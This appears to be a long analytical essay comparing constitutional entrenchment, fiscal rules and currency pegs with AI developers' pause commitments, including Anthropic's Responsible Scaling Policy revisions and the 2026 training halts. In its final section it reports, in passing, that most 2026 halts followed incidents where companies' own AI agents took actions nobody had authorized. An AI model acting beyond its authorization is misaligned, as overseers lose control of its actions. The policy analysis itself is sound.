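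In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster described constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself. By 2000, in *Ulysses Unbound*, he was quoting the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this was a little too strong but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. A majority that expects to lose the next election has a reason to entrench its policies, and the people it restrains never agreed to them. An AI company's founders may bind later managers in the same way, which could still protect the public but would not be self-control.

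The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron turned this into a democratic objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew that the song would overpower his judgement, but citizens who want to change an entrenched rule may have thought carefully and reached a different conclusion. Waldron imagines a woman who settles her religious doubts, locks away her theology books and gives a friend the key. Later her doubts return and she asks for the key back. If the friend refuses, he takes one side in an argument she is having with herself. Similarly, judges who enforce an entrenched right against a later majority take sides in a disagreement among citizens.

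Stephen Holmes argued in *Passions and Constraint* (1995) that some constitutional restraints make it easier for later majorities to rule. He compared constitutional rules to grammar, which restricts what a speaker can say but also makes it possible to say anything complicated. A parliament that had to decide each year how to hold elections and count votes would have little time to govern, and whoever won the first argument might prevent any later ones.

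Holmes's answer works best for rules of procedure. Requiring a company to publish its test results before a launch helps later directors make an informed decision. A fixed capability threshold makes part of the decision for them, so it is more open to Waldron's objection. But Waldron was defending citizens' right to govern themselves, and a company's directors have no comparable right to decide how much danger strangers should bear.

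### The American deficit targets

By the mid-1980s nearly everyone in Congress said the federal deficit was too large but had programs to protect. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set falling deficit targets that would reach zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the year's target by more than a small margin, automatic cuts would make up the difference, half from defense and half from other programs. Congress exempted Social Security and several programs for the poor. The cuts were meant to be so unpleasant that both parties would prefer to negotiate.

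| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The first cuts, in March 1986, were small. Meeting the 1988 deficit target would have required much larger ones, so in September 1987 Congress raised the target by $36 billion and postponed a balanced budget to 1993. Because the targets were set in an ordinary statute, Congress could change the limits on its own budget by an ordinary vote.

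Congress first had the Comptroller General, who runs its audit office, decide officially whether the deficit was too large. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress could remove could not order the executive branch to make cuts. The 1987 law gave the decision to the president's budget office, which had a strong incentive to forecast a small deficit. Only the forecast at the start of the year counted, so a deficit that grew later triggered no cuts. Congress also met targets on paper by moving a military payday from one fiscal year to another. An AI developer that runs its own capability tests has similar opportunities to avoid a pause.

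In the autumn of 1990, during a recession and while the government was paying for failed savings banks, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law called for automatic cuts of more than $80 billion, roughly a third of spending on the programs exposed to them. Neither party would accept this. Congress and President George H. W. Bush instead agreed on tax increases and spending limits meant to save nearly $500 billion over five years, and Congress replaced the old system. The threat of the cuts had forced them to negotiate, even though they never carried them out.

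The new law capped the spending that Congress votes on each year and required Congress to pay for new tax cuts or benefits. Congress controlled both, whereas a recession could raise the deficit whatever Congress did. The caps held fairly well until the budget moved into surplus in 1998. Congress then used the emergency exception freely, applying it to $4.5 billion for the 2000 census, even though the Constitution requires a census every ten years.

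### France, Germany and the 3% limit

Countries that share the euro promise to keep their annual deficits below 3% of national income. Germany pressed for strict enforcement in the 1990s because it worried about governments that were less careful with their budgets. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, monitors deficits, but at that time it could only recommend each step toward a fine, and the member countries' finance ministers had to approve that step.

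Germany and France exceeded the limit in 2002, and by 2003 their deficits were around 4%. In November 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to issue formal orders to both countries, the last stage before sanctions. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and several other governments expected to need leniency themselves. The ministers declined to issue the orders and suspended the procedure, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004, but it did not require the ministers to issue the orders. In 2005 the governments rewrote the rules to allow longer deadlines and accept more justifications for exceeding the limit.

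In 2011, after the euro debt crisis, the EU reversed the default on fines for member countries, so that a fine the Commission recommends takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. The first serious test came in 2016, when Spain and Portugal had failed to correct their deficits and the Commission recommended fines of zero. The reform had made the Commission's recommendations harder for ministers to block, but it had not made the Commission more willing to punish a member country.

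### The German debt brake

Germany added a limit on deficits to its constitution in 2009. From 2016, the federal government could run a deficit of no more than 0.35% of national income, after adjusting for booms and recessions. Parliament could suspend the limit in a natural disaster or another emergency beyond the state's control, but it had to adopt a repayment plan. Changing the rule required a two-thirds vote in both the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments.

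Parliament suspended the limit during the pandemic, and the government later tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled the transfer illegal. The government had to find the money elsewhere, and a year later the governing coalition collapsed in a budget dispute. This is the only one of the three cases in which a court made a government change its plans to comply with the rule.

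Germany loosened its constitutional debt brake in March 2025, although Friedrich Merz, the incoming chancellor, had campaigned on keeping it. After the February election, parties outside the political center held more than a third of the seats in the new Bundestag, enough to block an amendment, but the old Bundestag could still legally vote until the new one met on 25 March. On 4 March Merz and his future coalition partners proposed to exempt most defense spending and borrow €500 billion for infrastructure. The old Bundestag approved the amendment on 18 March by 513 votes to 207, only 24 more than it needed, and the Bundesrat followed three days later.

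Merz needed the Greens' votes, and in return they obtained €100 billion of the new fund for climate spending. The two-thirds requirement therefore gave a third party a say over the terms, even though it delayed the change by only 17 days. It is harder to judge whether Germany gave in to temptation or responded to new information. Its leaders had recently come to doubt that the United States would defend Europe, and the legislators who wrote the 2009 rule might well have exempted defense had they foreseen this. New information is a less convincing explanation for the spending on roads and railways, which Germany already knew it would have to repair.

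### Do fiscal rules reduce deficits?

Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter combined the results of 30 studies in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (2018). On average, the studies found that countries with fiscal rules had tighter budgets. The evidence was weaker in studies that tried to allow for the possibility that careful governments are more likely to adopt rules. The same problem is the main difficulty in research on central banks.

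Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud tried to separate the two in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?* (2020), which covers 142 countries from 1985 to 2015. Governments often copy their neighbors, so Caselli and Reynaud used the spread of rules among nearby countries to predict which governments would adopt one for reasons unrelated to their own budgets. With this method, the average benefit of a rule disappeared, but well-designed rules still reduced deficits. The method assumes that a neighbor's rule affects a country's budget only by encouraging that country to adopt its own. This may not hold, since neighbors also share recessions.

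Another study, by Caselli and Philippe Wingender, found that the EU's 3% deficit limit made large deficits less common, but also surpluses, and more countries ended up close to 3%. A capability threshold could have the same effect on AI developers, who might treat any model just below it as safe enough to release. If danger rises steadily with capability, the threshold could make a developer that would otherwise have stopped earlier less careful.

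### What a supermajority can protect

In a legislature of 100 members, 50 opponents can block a change under ordinary majority rule, while 34 can block it under a two-thirds rule. Entrenchment therefore alters the result only when between 34 and 49 members want to keep the existing law. If 60 want to keep it, it survives under either threshold, and if only ten do, it can be changed under either. Merz hurried because opponents of his change would have held more than a third of the seats in the new Bundestag.

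Opponents who are too few to block a change still gain time to object in public. The American targets could not change without a new law, and the four governments that lost the vote in 2003 could tell everyone what the others had done. How much these objections matter depends on whether outsiders will punish the breach. Investors can sell a government's bonds, and voters can remove it from office, but French and German voters in 2003 had little wish to punish their governments for avoiding spending cuts.

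A two-thirds rule would therefore add little at an AI company whose directors would all profit from a launch. A waiting period that outlasts the temptation would be more useful, if the directors can't shorten it by the same vote.

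## Case histories: currency pegs and currency boards

A government can abandon a fixed exchange rate in an afternoon, whereas Merz's coalition needed two weeks to loosen Germany's debt brake. Many governments have abandoned a peg after promising for months that they never would. As with a pause promise, the burden of keeping a fixed exchange rate can grow every month.

### How a peg works

A currency peg is a government's promise to keep the price of its money fixed against another currency, such as the dollar. When people sell the country's money, the central bank buys it with foreign currency from its reserves. It can also raise interest rates, so that people earn more by holding the money. When people want to buy the currency instead, the central bank can create as much of it as they want. The bank therefore risks running out of reserves only when it is trying to stop its currency from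 falling.

A currency board is stricter than an ordinary peg. By law, the country can issue money only against foreign reserves, at a fixed exchange rate. A board with a dollar for every peso it has issued can buy them all back. It can't print money to cover the government's deficit, and it can do little for a bank in trouble. But the legislature can repeal the law, and the reserves don't cover bank deposits. If people hold 20 billion pesos in cash and 80 billion in the bank, reserves of $20 billion won't be enough if they try to change it all into dollars.

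Governments used currency pegs and currency boards to make their promises of low inflation more credible. A country with a history of inflation could fix its currency to that of a country whose central bank people trusted, such as West Germany. In Rogoff's terms, it appointed a conservative central banker whom its own politicians could not dismiss. Anyone could check the exchange rate daily. However, the foreign bank set interest rates to suit its own economy, not that of the country with the peg.

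### Two beliefs that both come true

Obstfeld (1995) argues in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* that speculators' incentives depend on how much discomfort their speculation causes the government. Suppose leaving a peg would do a government 10 units of harm, while keeping it would do 6 if traders expect the peg to survive and 12 if they expect it to fail. The government then keeps the peg if traders expect it to survive and leaves if they expect it to fail. Either expectation comes true, although the government's preferences are the same in both cases.

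Doubt about a currency peg makes the peg more expensive to keep, partly by raising interest rates. If traders see a one-in-four chance that a currency will lose 12% within a month, they expect to lose 3% on average by holding it. They will want about 3% a month in extra interest to make up for that, which is more than 36% a year, and the country's firms and homeowners have to pay it.

The earlier inflation example can illustrate a similar effect from wages. Suppose a peg requires zero inflation. If people expect the peg to last, the government loses 4 by keeping it and 2.67 by devaluing, so it would gain 1.33 by devaluing. If people expect 2% inflation, they agree on higher wages in advance. Keeping the peg then pushes output two points below normal. The government loses 9 by keeping the peg and 6 by devaluing, so it would gain 3 by devaluing. A penalty of 2 for devaluing would save the peg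 if people expected it to last, but not if they expected 2% inflation. The penalty would have to exceed 3 to rule out a self-fulfilling collapse.

The traders also have to guess what other traders will do. In another of Obstfeld's examples, two traders each hold 6 units of the currency, and selling them costs a trader 1. If the government has reserves of 20, the peg survives even if both sell, and if it has 6, either trader can break the peg alone. With reserves of 10, they can break it only if both sell. A trader who sells alone loses 1, but each gains 1.5 if both sell, so the peg survives only as long as each expects the other not to sell.

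An escape clause lets a government devalue in an emergency but commits it to keeping the peg otherwise. Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997) accepts that a well-designed clause can improve matters in principle. But if people doubt that the government will use it only in emergencies, the result may be much worse than an irrevocable peg. Unemployment and real interest rates can stay too high for long periods even if the government never devalues. Likewise, in the inflation example, a government that keeps a peg nobody trusts loses 9, compared with 6 if it had never promised anything.

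### When toughness makes the next promise weaker

In Barro and Gordon's account of reputation, a government earns trust by keeping its word. Masson and Drazen (1994), in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*, show that a tough policy can instead reduce trust. The government shows resolve by following the policy, but the policy may also raise unemployment, and if unemployment persists, the government will find another month of the policy harder to bear.

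Suppose traders think a government is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak government abandons its currency peg if keeping it for a month costs more than 10, and a strong one does so only if it costs more than 14. The first month's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15. A weak government would therefore leave half the time and a strong one a tenth of the time, so traders put the chance of a devaluation at 30%. If the government keeps the peg that month, traders then think it is 64% likely to be strong.

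If nothing else has changed, the chance of a devaluation in the second month falls to 24%. But if high interest rates have put people out of work and raised the whole range of costs by 3, so that it now runs from 8 to 18, the chance rises to 54%. Traders then trust the government's promise less than they did a month ago, even though they think better of the government itself.

Masson and Drazen found support for their theory in the gap between French and German interest rates. *The Persistence of Unemployment Under a Fixed Exchange Rate Peg* describes how higher unemployment can lead people to expect a devaluation, which raises interest rates and increases unemployment further. The study applies this idea to the French franc, which speculators attacked in 1992 and 1993. France never formally devalued, but in August 1993 European governments widened the permitted range for most of their currencies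 from 2.25% to 15% on either side of the central rate.

### Sterling, September 1992

Britain joined the European exchange rate mechanism, a system of linked currencies, in October 1990. It promised to keep the pound within 6% of 2.95 German marks, which made the lowest permitted rate about 2.78. Germany had just reunified and was borrowing heavily, so its central bank kept interest rates high to contain inflation. Britain was in recession and needed lower rates. By the summer of 1992 British unemployment was about 10%, and most homeowners had mortgages whose payments rose with interest rates.

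On 10 September the prime minister, John Major, publicly ruled out devaluation. Six days later traders sold huge amounts of pounds. The government raised its main interest rate from 10% to 12% that morning and announced in the afternoon that it would go to 15% the next day. Traders kept selling because few of them believed a government would keep rates at 15% in a recession. That evening the finance minister, Norman Lamont, announced that Britain was suspending its membership.

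Traders who bet against the pound could gain far more than they risked. Someone who borrowed £100 million and sold it at 2.78 marks could buy it back at the end of the year at about 2.45, for a profit of roughly £13 million. If the peg had held for another week, he would have lost at most about £230,000 in interest at 12%. The Treasury later estimated the public's loss at £3.3 billion.

Obstfeld and Rogoff's *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995) uses Britain's experience to argue that rich countries rarely lack the reserves to defend a peg. But the defense can be very costly to the rest of the economy if traders doubt that the authorities will use those reserves. Sweden went much further than Britain, raising its overnight lending rate to 500% on the same day. It kept its peg then but gave it up on 19 November.

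Leaving did less harm than Major had predicted. Britain cut its interest rate to 6% by January 1993, the economy recovered, and inflation stayed low. The Conservatives lost their reputation for economic competence, but the country was probably better off outside. A failed commitment may therefore be one that the government should have abandoned sooner.

### Argentina, 1991 to 2002

Argentina's prices rose by more than 2,000% in 1990. From April 1991, the convertibility law fixed the currency to the dollar, at one peso per dollar once Argentina introduced the new peso. The central bank had to back the money it issued with reserves, although up to a third of these could be Argentine government bonds payable in dollars. Inflation fell below 5% by 1994, and output grew by more than a third in four years.

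The law survived a severe test in 1995, when a crisis in Mexico frightened investors. Depositors withdrew almost a fifth of their money from Argentine banks, and unemployment passed 18%, but the government kept the peg. Borrowers and lenders then became more willing to write contracts in dollars. This made abandoning the peg more damaging, since a devaluation would bankrupt people who earned pesos and owed dollars.

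In January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall by more than a third, which made Argentine goods too expensive. Without a devaluation, Argentine wages and prices had to come down, but consumer prices fell by only about 1% a year. Public debt kept growing. Fernando de la Rúa had won the 1999 election on a promise to keep the peso equal to the dollar, and most of the public still supported the peg in 2001.

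Depositors were less confident than voters, and about a fifth of deposits left the banks during 2001. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Riots followed, dozens of people died, and de la Rúa resigned on 20 December. Three days later an interim president stopped payment on more than $80 billion of public debt. Congress ended convertibility on 6 January 2002, and by June a dollar cost almost four pesos. Unemployment reached 21.5% in May, and output in 2002 was about 18% lower than in 1998.

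Argentina had made its promise more believable by making it more painful to break. This kept the peg in place through the crisis of 1995, but it also left the government with no acceptable way to abandon the peg later. The government held on through three years of recession, then lost the peg, the banks' solvency and its own creditworthiness within weeks. Leaving the peg in 1997, when the economy was growing and investors were still willing to lend, would probably have done far less damage, but few politicians saw a reason to give up a peg that was working.

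### The Swiss franc floor

Switzerland had the opposite problem. During the euro crisis, investors bought so many francs that Swiss exporters could hardly compete. On 6 September 2011 the Swiss National Bank promised not to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and said it would buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency. It could keep this promise because it could create as many francs as it needed.

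By the end of 2014 the bank owned about 500 billion francs' worth of foreign currency, roughly three-quarters of Switzerland's annual output. Every fall in the euro made these holdings worth less, and the European Central Bank was preparing to buy bonds on a scale likely to push the euro down further. On 12 January 2015 the Swiss bank's vice-chairman said publicly that the floor would remain a cornerstone of its policy. The bank abandoned it three days later. By that evening a euro bought only about one franc, and Swiss shares had lost almost 9%. The bank reported a loss of about 50 billion francs for the first half of the year. Outside Switzerland, several currency brokers failed or needed rescue, and hundreds of thousands of Polish families with mortgages in francs suddenly owed far more.

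The central bank could hardly have warned them. If it had announced on Monday that the floor would end on Thursday, traders would have bought francs at 1.20 first and left the bank with the losses. Officials therefore had to keep defending the floor until they dropped it, whatever they intended, so listeners could learn almost nothing from the vice-chairman's assurance.

### Boards that held or ended by plan

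Hong Kong fixed its dollar at 7.80 to the US dollar in October 1983, after worry about the territory's return to China set off a panic. The peg has lasted more than four decades. Speculators attacked it in October 1997, and the overnight interest rate briefly reached 280%. They attacked again in 1998, also betting that high rates would push down share prices, and the authorities spent about $15 billion buying shares to defeat them. Keeping the peg was painful long after the attacks ended. Consumer prices fell for most of the next six years, and unemployment passed 8% in 2003. But wages and rents also fell, and the government had large savings, so it did not need to borrow from nervous investors.

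Estonia introduced a currency board in 1992, fixing the kroon to the German mark and later to the euro. In 2009 output fell by almost 15%, and by early 2010 nearly a fifth of the workforce was unemployed. The government cut public salaries and raised taxes, and wages also fell in many private firms. Estonia had very little public debt and was close to qualifying for the euro, which it adopted in January 2011 at the existing exchange rate.

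Bulgaria set up its currency board in July 1997, a few months after prices more than tripled in a single month. It then reduced its public debt sharply, and the board survived the failure of one of the country's largest banks in 2014. The government hoped to adopt the euro in 2024 and then in 2025, but missed both dates because inflation was too high. In June 2025 the European Commission and the European Central Bank judged Bulgaria ready, and it adopted the euro on 1 January 2026 at the rate the board had maintained.

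Estonia and Bulgaria could announce their exits years ahead because the exchange rate would not change. Traders therefore could not profit by buying or selling the currency just before the date, as they could have in Switzerland.

### How long pegs last

In 1995 Obstfeld and Rogoff wrote that "literally only a handful of countries" had kept tightly fixed rates continuously for five years or more. They identified another 27 small countries with lasting pegs. *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes* (Klein and Shambaugh, 2006) covers 125 countries from 1973 to 2004, with the smallest countries left out. It counts a currency as pegged only if it stayed within 2% of a central rate for a whole calendar year, whatever the government declared. By this measure there were 398 separate pegs, with a median length of two years and an average of 4.67.

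A peg that lasted longer than two years was likely to last much longer. This may mean that pegs become less likely to fail as they age, but it could also mean that the weak ones fail early. Suppose half of all pegs have a 50% chance of failing each year and the other half have a 5% chance. After two years, 78% of the surviving pegs are from the 5% group, and the average annual chance of failure has dropped from 27.5% to about 15%, although no individual peg has become safer.

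Klein and Shambaugh also found that governments often restored a peg soon after breaking it. The median period without a peg, like the median peg, lasted two years. They conclude that a country with a peg today is likely to have a steadier future exchange rate than one without. So a breach doesn't show that a government's later promises are worthless, though it still harms people who relied on the earlier promise, such as Argentines who had borrowed in dollars.

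### What separated the survivors

| Arrangement | Means of defense | Ability to bear the cost | Public support | Planned exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1990–92 | Reserves and foreign loans | Weak: recession and variable-rate mortgages | Fading | None |
| Argentina, 1991–2002 | Reserves covered most of the currency, not deposits | Weak: slow-moving prices and growing debt | Strong almost to the end | None |
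| Switzerland, 2011–15 | Unlimited francs | Strong, but with growing risk of losses | Broad | No date |
| Hong Kong, since 1983 | Reserves covered the currency | Strong: falling wages and large savings | Steady | None |
| Estonia, 1992–2011 | Reserves covered the currency | Strong: falling wages and little debt | Steady | Euro |
| Bulgaria, 1997–2026 | Reserves covered the currency | Strong after it reduced its debt | Strong for the board, divided over the euro | Euro |

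Reserves helped but did not decide whether a peg survived. Switzerland could create unlimited francs to defend its cap on the currency's value but abandoned it anyway, while Argentina's reserves could not protect its banks. Public support did not guarantee survival either. Argentine voters wanted to keep the peg even as depositors withdrew their money.

A country's ability to endure the hardship of keeping its peg fits the cases better. Hong Kong and Estonia went through deep recessions without needing emergency loans, and their wages fell enough to make their goods competitive again. Hong Kong has kept its peg without a planned exit, but in Estonia and Bulgaria the prospect of adopting the euro gave people a reason to put up with hardship that would eventually end. These are only six famous cases, and the countries differed in many other ways. Hong Kong and Estonia are also small, open economies,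 where a stable exchange rate matters more than it does in Britain.

Governments can also leave a peg while their currency is strong. Eichengreen and Rose set out the case for countries such as China to do this when growth is strong and inflation is a problem, because a rising currency would help hold prices down. Leaving at such a time is politically difficult for the same reason that Argentina did not leave its peg in 1997.

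### A pause under the same pressure

A developer that pauses while rivals continue also loses more each quarter. Suppose it loses 6 in the first quarter of a pause, and the loss grows by 2 each quarter as its rivals advance. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 15, and the company only looks one quarter ahead, it holds for five quarters and gives up in the sixth, when it would lose 16. Raising the penalty to 25 extends the pause to ten quarters. A penalty therefore sustains a pause for a limited time, and whether it is large enough depends on how long the safeguards take. If they take eight quarters, only the larger penalty is enough.

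The smaller penalty would have even less effect on a company that looked further ahead. Such a company would foresee abandoning the pause in the sixth quarter, after spending 50 but before the safeguards were ready. If it values only a completed pause, it has no reason to start one. Its promise would seem firm to outsiders until the trigger fired, and then the company would break it immediately.

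Investors and staff can put pressure on a paused company as speculators do on a currency peg, but sometimes for the opposite reason. A trader sells a currency because he doubts the peg, whereas an investor may leave a paused company because he believes the pause will last, and an engineer who wants to train frontier models may resign for the same reason. Doubts about the pause can raise the cost of continuing it by changing what rivals and managers do. A rival that had also paused may resume if it expects this developer to do so, which raises the cost of waiting, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Managers who expect an early restart may keep their teams on standby instead of moving them to safeguards. If such reactions raised the cost of pausing for another quarter from 6 to 12, and a breach cost 10, the company would be in the same position as the government in Obstfeld's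 model.

A developer's reserves are its cash and its income from existing models. If it has 60 in the bank and spends 5 a month more than it earns, it can pause for a year. If two lenders could each demand 40 back at any time, one demand would cut the pause to four months, and both at once would be more than it could repay. A developer could protect itself by taking long-term loans before it reaches a trigger for pausing, or by keeping its fixed costs low enough that income from older products covers them.

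The parallel is weakest on who profits when the commitment breaks. A currency trader makes money when the peg collapses, so he has a reason to cause the collapse. Nobody can short a pause in this way. A rival that hires the paused company's engineers benefits if the pause lasts. The closest thing to a speculator is an investor who buys shares cheaply during the pause and then urges the board to launch. If the company is worth 70 while paused and 100 after a launch, a 10% stake would earn him 3. But he has to persuade the directors, whereas a currency trader only has to sell. The pressure also builds more slowly, because employees take weeks to leave and rivals take months to catch up. A board therefore has time to consult outsiders, which Lamont did not have on 16 September. But a board can also resume training in secret, whereas Lamont could not hide a fall in the exchange rate.

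A developer can say openly how a pause will end, as Estonia and Bulgaria did with their currency pegs and Switzerland could not, because there is no rush to sell before a pause ends. An announced date might still encourage rivals to launch first, so a condition would be safer. The escape clauses in AI frameworks mostly describe when a company may stop keeping its promise, not what would fulfil it. A developer could promise to stay paused until a named outside body confirms that its safeguards work, or until a law with equally strict requirements takes effect. In the second case the restraint would continue under a new authority, much as Bulgaria's exchange rate did. If the safeguards were late, the outside body could postpone the restart without the company breaking its promise.

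## What AI developers promised and what they did, 2023 to 2026

AI developers began promising to pause in 2023. In 2026, two of the largest stopped some of their work for weeks at a time, but the promises played little part in those decisions. Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise without announcing a pause under it, and most of the 2026 halts followed incidents in which the companies' own AI agents did things nobody had authorized.

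### Promises with exits

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models." The pause would begin whenever the company's ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency," and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how this exception expanded. At first it covered cases such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could also help defend against it.

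METR proposed a different escape clause the same month. A developer could keep scaling if it thought the risk from other companies' scaling was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Few chief executives would want to make that admission, so the requirement would discourage developers from using the clause.

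Later clauses were easier for companies to invoke. In the second version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. In its revised framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

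A clause that applies when any rival releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards is likely to apply most of the time in a crowded industry. If a developer has ten rivals, and each independently has a 20% chance of releasing such a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 89%.

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. No company scored above 50% for a clear rule on when it would halt development, and the best overall score was 35%. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company with a vague one might still behave well. But customers and employees can hardly object to a breach if they can't tell what the company promised.

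### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

Anthropic had come to describe its policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Williams and Freund list several other changes.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | No training or deployment until safeguards reduce it | No such promise |
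| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Anthropic's own obligation at a later level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommended "strong argument," at a higher threshold |
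| If rivals are less careful | Start strict, with a right to loosen | Start looser, and tighten if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises, whatever its competitors do, to maintain at least its third-level protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. These include filters on dangerous requests and controls on access to the model weights. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

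Anthropic replaced the pause promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals for the coming months and years, which the company calls "ambitious but achievable" but not "hard commitments." In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. Anthropic could therefore conclude in a report that the industry's risks are unacceptably high and still go ahead. An outsider must review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has cut a significant amount of the text. A third party also checks once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

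Both versions in the last row of the table let Anthropic take account of its rivals, but the default changed. Previously the company had to invoke an exception before going ahead with weaker safeguards, and had to lobby the government when it did. Now it can go ahead without one, and a stricter standard applies only if somebody shows that rivals have adopted such a standard or that Anthropic is clearly in the lead.

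### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that some of the old policy's targets were out of reach. Even the third-level protections had taken enormous effort, and he doesn't think anyone can currently meet the highest of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable states. A pause that depended on such a standard would last until somebody invented the means to meet it. He is probably right, and the earlier example of an agent who never lifts a halt suggests that the company would then remove the restraint. But an unreachable target is a reason to write a better condition for ending a pause, and doesn't by itself justify having no pause.

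He also argues that the old policy put pressure on staff to judge models as falling below the threshold, because declaring that a model had crossed it could be ruinously expensive. The record partly supports this. In May 2025 Anthropic resisted that pressure by applying its third-level protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having settled whether the model had crossed the threshold. About a week earlier, however, it had made those protections easier to meet by narrowing the security standard, which no longer required protection against certain insiders. Having an outside judge decide whether a model had crossed the threshold might have relieved the pressure on staff without removing the promise.

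Testing models for dangerous capabilities turned out to be harder than Anthropic had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the danger was low. But passing such a test doesn't show that a model would help an amateur produce a weapon. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that newer models are available by the time they end.

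When a model can't be shown to be either safe or dangerous, whether its developer must pause depends on who has the burden of proof. A company that must pause until it can show that a model is safe might be paused for years, but it might never pause if somebody first has to show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic erred on the side of caution with Claude Opus 4, when that meant turning on safeguards it had nearly finished, but doing the same at the next level might have meant stopping.

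Karnofsky's most important argument is that Anthropic would achieve little by stopping alone, because less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this argument if rivals would race regardless of what Anthropic did, since the danger in the model comes from whichever firm is ahead. METR and Anthropic had already addressed this concern in 2023, when both wrote clauses about reckless rivals. Karnofsky says he has since learned that governments were much less interested in slowing AI than he had hoped, and that voluntary promises were therefore not turning into law.

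If Anthropic had known in 2023 what it knew in 2026 about testing and regulation, it would quite possibly have written version 3.0 at the start. But it already knew in 2023 most of what it needed to know about competition. Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, and conclude that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

### What the critics say was broken

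One critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. He exempted Karnofsky, whose published work had always allowed for escape clauses. Other critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the pause from an if-then promise. Karnofsky replied that he would have expected a first attempt at such a policy to change drastically. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of those promises.

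A pause promise poses Kydland and Prescott's problem only if somebody gives the company something in return for it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that people did. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't say that the pause promise was one of those practices, but it was among the best known. A researcher who joined because of the promise can resign, but she can't get back the years she has already worked there.

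Critics also say that a promise the company can revise at will was never a promise to pause. By Elster's strict standard, they have been right since 2023, because the policy removed none of Anthropic's later options. By the looser standard, it matters how much withdrawing the promise harmed Anthropic. Some people lost trust in the company's other commitments, as Williams and Freund report. But nine months later Anthropic listed its shares, and investors valued it at $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Many things affect such a valuation, and some investors may have been glad that Anthropic withdrew the promise. Still, it is hard to find a penalty here that would have stopped a company from doing something it badly wanted to do.

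Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because an honest statement is better than a promise the company wouldn't follow. That seems right of the three, but Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let an outside body decide when the escape clause applied.

### The halts of 2026

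| When | Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training |
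| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced at the time |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

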